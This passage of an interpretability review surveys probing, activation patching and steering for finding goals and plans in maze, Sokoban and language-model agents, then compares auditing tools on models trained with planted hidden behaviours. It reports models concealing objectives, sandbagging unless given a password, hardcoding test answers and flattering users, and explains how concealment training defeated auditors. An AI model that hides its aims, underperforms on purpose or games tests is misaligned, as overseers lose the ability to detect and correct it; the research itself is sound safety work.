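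It does report the reverse comparison. For the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, compared with 61.1% for the largest. The published averages imply roughly this split for every 100 moves.

| Grid | Right on both | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 89 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
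| 15 by 15 | 66 | 13 | 13 | 8 |

A decoded map that closely matched what the agent acted on should predict the agent's moves better than the true grid does. The decoded map predicted them worse on small grids and about as well on the largest ones. Averaged over all sizes, the true grid accounted for 87% of moves and the decoded map for 82.5%.

The researchers attribute this gap to the way they reduced a blurred map to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But each extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal, so some improvement was inevitable. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of candidates, chosen at random near the real positions.

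A simpler reason to doubt that the agent relied on this map is that the exact grid was still in the prompt. A language model can attend to any earlier token while it reasons, so the agent had little need for an imprecise summary.

### Reading the plan

To look for a plan, the researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations. It predicted all ten at once so that it couldn't guess later moves from its earlier predictions. The best version got the next move right 66.5% of the time with activations from after the reasoning and 41.5% with activations from before it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

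The earlier activations were more informative about longer stretches of moves. From these, the decoder got all of the first five moves correct in 7.3% of runs. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the layout and the longer route towards the next move.

The result for the next move is solid but unsurprising, since the model is about to output that move. The 7.3% for five moves is harder to interpret. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but real routes often go straight for several squares. If one route in six began with five identical moves, a decoder that found the first move 41.5% of the time and repeated it would get all five right about 7% of the time.

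The decoder might also have worked out the route itself from the positions of the agent and the goal. The researchers checked this by varying the decoder's size, since a larger decoder should be better at navigating. The four-layer version did no better overall than the two-layer one, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But larger decoders also need more training data, and 3,000 runs may have been too few. Runs in which the agent takes a detour would provide a better test, because a decoder that reads the agent's plan should predict the detour instead of the shortest route.

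It is also unclear whether the agent had a ten-move plan. It received a new prompt after every step and chose again, so it may not have planned its fifth move at all when it made its first.

### Swapping activations between grids

Probing can't show that the model used the information the probe detected, so the researchers also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They chose pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. If the copied activations carried the information that determined the agent's choice, the agent should switch to a move that was optimal on the other grid.

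Copying the activations at just one of the three layers tested never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, both at the grid's tokens and at the token just before the answer. As a control, the researchers copied activations between grids that called for the same move. The move stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the copying itself didn't disrupt the model.

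This success is limited because neither intervention shows that the agent used the decoded map to navigate. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid to read, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer. The map was decoded from the tokens between the prompt and the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues accept that the causal link is an open question. They think the information may be spread over several layers, so changing one would have little effect. Researchers have redirected the behaviour of other agents by changing an internal representation of the goal.

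### Where the labels for a goal come from

The grid study had reliable labels because the researchers knew where they had put the G, but those labels describe the prompt. A probe that finds the G shows that the model represents what is in that square, just as a probe that finds a wall would. We can't infer from either result that the agent's goal is to reach that square.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting, intending or supposing that something is the case, are central to explaining and predicting what people do. He argues that they are likely to be just as important for understanding AI systems. Finding a concept inside a model isn't enough to identify the model's attitude. A model with an active representation of "the server is offline" might believe that the server is offline, want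 it to be, or be imagining it for a story, and each possibility has different implications for safety.

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are currently active, from dispositional ones, which a person or system has even when they are inactive. For example, someone can want to visit Japan while thinking about lunch. A probe applied to one input is best suited to finding occurrent attitudes, so, like the sleeper-agent probe, it could miss a harmful aim that is inactive at the time.

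A more direct approach is to train a classifier to detect goal-directedness. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a behavioural definition and tested it in small artificial environments. Policies that scored highly tended to avoid standing still and to move to places with many onward options, which earlier work had linked to seeking power. The researchers then fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others unchanged. Some of the training used sparse loss functions, which give feedback on few outcomes, and some used dense ones, which give feedback on many. A classifier trained on the LoRA activations learned to distinguish the two, and it became more accurate the longer the models had trained, even on a different dataset.

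This method presupposes which systems have goals. The classifier's labels record the type of training, and sparse training counts as goal-directed only if one already accepts the proposed definition. The classifier might have learned to recognise a by-product of sparse training that is unrelated to goals. Other ways of labelling have the same problem. Labels from a behavioural measure, for example, depend on the goals and test conditions the analyst chose. A classifier could still help apply an agreed definition quickly to many systems, but it can't show that the definition is right.

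### Whether single neurons are readable

A probe finds only properties that someone thought to label. If each unit of a network had a clear meaning, an analyst could read through the units and might find an aim that nobody had suspected. For several years, most researchers thought this was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

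The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept across many neurons, with the concepts overlapping. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that convert the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The drawback is that the analyst then studies an approximation of the original network.

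In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the need for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures have a history that explains them. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job.

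Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers for each token raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That test compared the passages with random text, so a fairly vague description could pass it. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

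Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's output has one function, which is to make the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

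According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is very different from knowing how millions of them work together.

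Activations may be harder to read in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their prediction error could rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An analyst following a single decision in a larger model therefore has many more neurons to read.

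Readable neurons would solve only part of the problem of finding a model's goals. We can't tell from a neuron that represents passwords whether the model's goal is to steal or protect them, which is the difficulty Chalmers describes. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a goal or plan may be spread just as widely.

Probes also still work better when labels are available. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts and now concentrates on nearer-term safety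 work, including monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

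## Testing whether a decoded goal or plan drives behaviour

A probe can decode a goal's position from activations that have no effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose an agent stands at a junction, and two of its units, h₁ and h₂, are both +1 when the goal is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. If the agent goes right whenever 2h₁ + 0h₂ is positive, a probe on h₂ will be correct every time, even though h₂ doesn't affect the move. To find out which unit affects the move, the analyst has to change one of them and see whether the agent goes in a different direction.

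Future actions can also be predictable when there is no plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but counting in twos doesn't require planning.

### Ways of changing an internal state

Activation patching is the most common test, and researchers also used it on the language model in the grid world. At the junction, it means copying an activation from a run with the goal on the left into a run with the goal on the right. Copying h₁ changes the total from 2 to −2, and the agent turns left, while copying h₂ changes nothing.

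Steering adds a vector to the activations. Developers use it to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. The vector can be a probe's weights or a difference between average activations, and the analyst can set its strength high enough to push the activations beyond any that a real input produces.

An interchange test checks a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. Suppose a network sees two pairs of colours and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that it checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The analyst picks the activations that supposedly hold the result for the first pair and swaps them between runs:

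- On "red red, blue green", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
- On "red blue, green green", the first pair doesn't match.
- If the first run receives the first-pair result from the second run, neither pair matches as far as the later steps are concerned, so the hypothesis predicts "yes".

The share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer is its interchange intervention accuracy.

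An influential early use of such edits involved the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. A non-linear probe could read the position of the pieces from the model's activations, and when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if its labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", so the representation had seemed complex only because of the earlier choice of labels.

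### What would count as evidence of a goal

The Othello model's board is a belief about the game. An edit must do more than change the output to show that a state is a goal. If the state holds an agent's target square, changing it to another square should send the agent there from different starting points and around different walls, using whatever moves each layout requires. The agent should also stay as competent as before. If the edit makes the agent step left in every layout, the state is closer to a command for the next move. If a random change of the same size has the same effect, the edit may only be disrupting the network.

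Even when an edit redirects an agent, the analyst may not know whether it changed a goal or a belief. An agent that seeks cheese will walk to an empty square if the edit makes it register cheese there. A maze containing both cheese and a key would help distinguish the two, because an agent whose goal has changed from cheese to keys should go to the key wherever it is.

### Redirecting a maze agent

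Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with 3.5 million weights, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it.

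About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. The move shouldn't be expected to change every time, because the new position sometimes calls for the same move and the agent sometimes ignores cheese. When the cheese was in the same place, the move still changed in 11% of mazes, so the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position.

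Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the per-step probability of walking straight to the chosen square. Over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This control is only partial, since at 0.647 per step the chance of walking ten steps straight to the target is about 1.3%. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

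Researchers computed a "cheese vector" for a maze-solving agent by taking its activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector had no effect. These results fit a changed belief about where the cheese is at least as well as a changed goal. A vector for how much the agent wants cheese should also have an effect when added, unless the desire is already at its maximum, whereas a vector for "there is cheese here" would add little when the cheese is already in view.

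### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of its rules. They trained linear probes to decode, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The results formed a map of arrows that often joined boxes to targets. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

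They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark one square with the direction that starts the long route. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

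| Edited layer | Agent takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors | Box takes the long route: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as large as the real ones, so disruption explains only a minority of the successes. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also shifted to the long route before the agent followed it. Each set of 200 levels consisted of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections, so the levels were less varied than 200 separate designs would have been.

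Editing was harder on standard difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and compared how well several probes predicted its future behaviour with how often edits along the probes' directions changed its actions as intended. They scored the predictions with F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

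| What the probe reads | Reading score | Successful edits, average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if any alternative direction worked. For the agent's own direction, the reading score alone would lead someone to greatly overestimate the effect of an edit.

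When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the worse plan and made a better one. It also tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. We would expect this if the arrows are a plan for solving the level and something the edits didn't change determines which plans count as good. The researchers looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value but couldn't find one.

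A year later, some of the same researchers showed that the weak effects were partly due to the probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the agent's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that stored paths. Erasing the memory these channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the old probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. So when an edit fails, the information may still affect behaviour, because the analyst may have edited the wrong activations.

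The success rate was highest, at 99.7%, for channels that hold only the agent's next action. These channels contain no plan, but they are very close to the output, so controlling the agent through them is easy. Ranking internal states by how strongly they affect behaviour would put the least goal-like ones at the top.

### Planning in language models

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether language models plan ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the next line, it had an active feature for "rabbit", the word it would use as the rhyme. Changing that feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

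Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in open models of up to 70 billion weights. In the larger models, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, this switched 63% of completions to the new rhyme. It had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so those models didn't use the rhyme information at the line break even where a probe could read it. They relied instead on the last word of the first line, and replacing the activations there did change the rhyme. The 63% figure is imprecise (interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, but steering on a larger set of prompts showed the same pattern.

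Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if an internal state causes a particular later word and also shapes the words before it to make that word fit, so storing a rhyme in advance is not enough. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar requirement. Hanna and Ameisen found short-range planning in the Qwen-3 family. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant" and correctly continued with "an" instead of "a". Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five helped models that had chosen the wrong article.

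In a test on couplets, researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before it did no more to set up the new rhyme than the original words did, so there was little sign that the models had planned the line around it. These models are small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so the result is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

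### States the network never enters

In the junction example, h₁ and h₂ always agree. Copying only h₁ from another run makes them disagree, which never happens normally, so the agent's response may not show how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is very general. Suppose two activations always stay within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The paper also shows that three popular methods produce unnatural states in practice.

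Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others can activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. If that pathway happens to produce the predicted output, the test appears to confirm a false hypothesis. The risk is greatest for values set by hand, such as the +5.5 in the maze or the multiplier of 7 that Hanna and Ameisen used for rhymes.

Copying a complete state from a real run is safer, but the copied state can still conflict with the rest of the network. The Sokoban researchers suspected this kind of conflict when their edits did not work as intended, because they had changed one square and left contradictory information in the others. An analyst can also measure how far an edited state is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags distant states and treats them as suspect if the edit produces at least a tenth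 of the effect under study. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty that keeps edited states close to normal ones, and in a language model this did not reduce accuracy on the interchange test.

### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible location for an algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed the interchange test perfectly, each in several places. So even a perfect score doesn't identify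 which algorithm the network uses or where it runs.

The problem is worse if the analyst may use any mathematical function to translate between activations and the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some translation makes the two match. A network's activations usually still identify its input, so a flexible enough translation can compute the hypothesised variable on its own and write back whatever activations produce the required output.

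They also showed this in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". With a flexible translation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though they couldn't do the task at all.

One reply is to limit how flexible the translation can be. Linear translations came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, so a linear match is much better evidence than a flexible one. But an analyst who uses only linear translations may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Researchers disagree about how common such storage is. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no case was known in which non-linearly stored information had a demonstrated causal role in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter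 and colleagues cite evidence that networks do store some concepts that way. With any limit, the analyst can run the same test on a random network to see how much of the score comes from the translation.

Testing an explanation on new inputs of the same kind as the original ones provides limited evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues scored their translations on held-out examples, and the random models still passed. A harder test is to use the explanation to predict a different kind of result. Taufeeque and colleagues' account of how the Sokoban agent extends its paths led them to predict that strengthening the responsible weights would let it hold longer plans. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They also found the same structures in four other networks that had trained separately. An explanation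 that only fitted the original examples would be unlikely to pass these tests.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the more pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control behaviour. As with rival goal models, this is enough for a safety argument only if the different explanations agree about every situation the system could meet.

### Backup mechanisms

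Failed tests can also mislead. Suppose the agent at the junction goes right if at least one of its two units is +1. When the goal is on the right, changing either unit alone has no effect, because the other is enough to make the agent go right. An analyst who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the agent's choice.

Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that carry information about the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Changing any single head had no measurable effect, and changing the top three together had almost none. Changing five together switched the rhyme in 46% of completions. A stricter version of the test gave 57%, close to the 63% from replacing everything at that point. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

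Testing components in groups reveals such backups, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of components. Ma and Rui narrowed the search by starting with the heads that attended most to the rhyme word. This works only if the analyst can guess well how the information travels. *Position* (2026) criticises researchers for often leaving such assumptions unstated, including the assumption that the parts they tested account for every causal route.

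### What a passed test supports

The maze experiments support the claim that, in mazes like the ones tested, 11 channels affect the agent's moves mainly by tracking the position of the cheese. They don't show that cheese is the agent's only goal, and in fact the agent also heads for the top-right corner. The researchers knew about the corner from watching the agent in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. An analyst who used only mazes like the training ones could have found the cheese channels, edited them successfully and never suspected a second goal. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

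To argue that a system has no other goal, an analyst would have to account for everything that can influence its choices, including mechanisms that are inactive in the tests. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the Sokoban agent's 96 channels, even though it has only 1.29 million weights and few networks of its complexity have been explained in such detail.

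## Black-box and white-box methods compared on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can compare detection methods directly when they already know which behaviour a model has. They train a behaviour into a model, train the model not to reveal it, and give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. They then vary the investigator's tools and count the correct identifications. Black-box tools have done best in the largest of these comparisons, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

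In 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described an early version of this comparison, a game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompt attacks and searches of the training data. Four teams and one model are too few to rank these tools.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, so they could run the game more than 11,000 times. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways:

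- To plant a behaviour, they used either 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrating it, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it.
- To teach concealment, they tricked the models into confessing and had another model rewrite the confessions. The weaker method trained on the rewritten replies. The stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

Anthropic reports that models trained on documents initially confessed on more than half of the test prompts, and that the stronger concealment training cut this to under 2%.

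The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a judge model accepted any of them. Each configuration had 16 runs on every model.

Most of the black-box tools changed how the investigator obtained text. These were prefilling, user sampling, which makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion, which drops the chat format and lets the model continue any text. Each also had a version in which another model wrote many varied prompts and the investigator received all the results at once. The remaining black-box tool, Petri, supplied summaries of conversations in which a separate auditing program had already tested the model.

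There were five white-box tools:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the labelled features that were most active while the model processed general questions.
- The logit lens took activations from an earlier layer and applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words. The result is a list of the words those activations already favoured.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described them in plain language.
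- Honesty steering added a vector for the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The investigator saw the replies with and without it.
- A second kind of steering used the difference between reply openings that draw out confessions and ordinary openings.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
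| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Much of the winning tools' lead comes from the models trained on documents. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models when concealment was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may simply reproduce them when it continues raw text.

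White-box tools helped only on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, where the five tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models trained on conversations with weaker concealment, the rate was about 34% for both the tools and plain chat. With stronger concealment, the white-box tools reduced success by 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations. The models trained on conversations with stronger concealment were the hardest. On these, 9 of the 12 black-box and white-box tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

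These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, and plain chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. The sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, the activation oracle to 14, and prefilling with generated prompts to 15. Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. No white-box tool helped with this one, but user sampling with generated prompts found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the behaviour.

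The investigator faced no penalty for wrong guesses, and every model had a planted behaviour to find. The success rates therefore don't measure how often a tool would lead someone to wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Good evidence that did not help

Some tools produced accurate evidence about the behaviour without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

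The investigator often barely used the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the reply with words the model would probably have produced anyway. The same three methods did much better when the prompts were generated automatically, because that removed this problem.

Other tools distracted the investigator from approaches that were working. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of these runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With Petri, successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs for models that defer to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for models that withhold information to protect animals. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator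 followed up these confessions.

The investigator sometimes missed the right hypothesis even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, the investigator attributed this to flattery.

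A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools, so the low white-box scores don't prove that the activations lacked the information.

### Finding a secret of a known kind

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by Cywiński and colleagues, made the search easier by telling the auditor, a small language model, which of three kinds of secret to look for. One model gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but refused to decode them. The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender.

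When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. A random guess at the gender would be right half the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also beat guessing from the conversation alone, but by a smaller margin. All the methods did poorly on the secret word, though prefilling did better when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

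White-box tools were more useful on ordinary questions that the model needed its secret to answer than on direct questions about the secret. The model could refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations then often revealed little. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings did not help the auditor, except that the original model could already decode some Base64. The useful information therefore came mostly from the secret, but the auditor had to choose a prompt that made the model use it.

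### Deliberate underperformance and false alarms

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models because auditors in a real audit don't know whether there is anything to find. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also retrain the models. The table gives the second team's confidence that each model was underperforming.

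| Model | What it really did | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

Without retraining, the team flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperformers. With retraining, it still flagged two of the three harmless models and missed one underperformer. The rules may have inflated these figures, because the team could win only by giving each underperformer at least 90%.

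Black-box methods caused most of the team's early mistakes. Cedar's errors looked natural because it had learned to imitate a real, weaker model. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team already trusted, but its errors looked suspicious because the team expected more from a model of its apparent size. In an easier practice game, black-box methods had produced no false alarms on three harmless models, none of which had odd habits.

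The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. Retraining gave clearer evidence. After training on one correct answer, Cedar improved sharply on the tests where it had been underperforming. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the team had run out of time to try it. The drawback is that it also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove underperformance, which is easier than proving that a particular model was hiding something.

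In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained models to describe their own behaviour. They trained one small set of added weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to new models built from the same original model. With these weights, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for text completion, only one point below the added weights.

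Cedar and Oak described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their replies, compared with 15.8% for models that weren't underperforming. A single such reply therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

### When a model's explanation is missing or false

A white-box tool can seem useful simply because nobody asked the model the right question. To control for this, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule that used up to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, while others learned a false explanation or none. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted other decisions.

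| Evidence | True explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Plus the best gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plus the logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Program that assumes a decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when its answers were truthful. When they weren't, gradient methods, which estimate how much each fact affects the decision, were the only white-box tools that reliably helped. The logit lens's output depended mainly on which fact was being read, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

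The program in the last row used no white-box information. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples, and with false explanations it was almost as accurate as the best gradient method. The hidden rules were decision trees, so correctly assuming the form of the rule helped nearly as much as having access to the weights.

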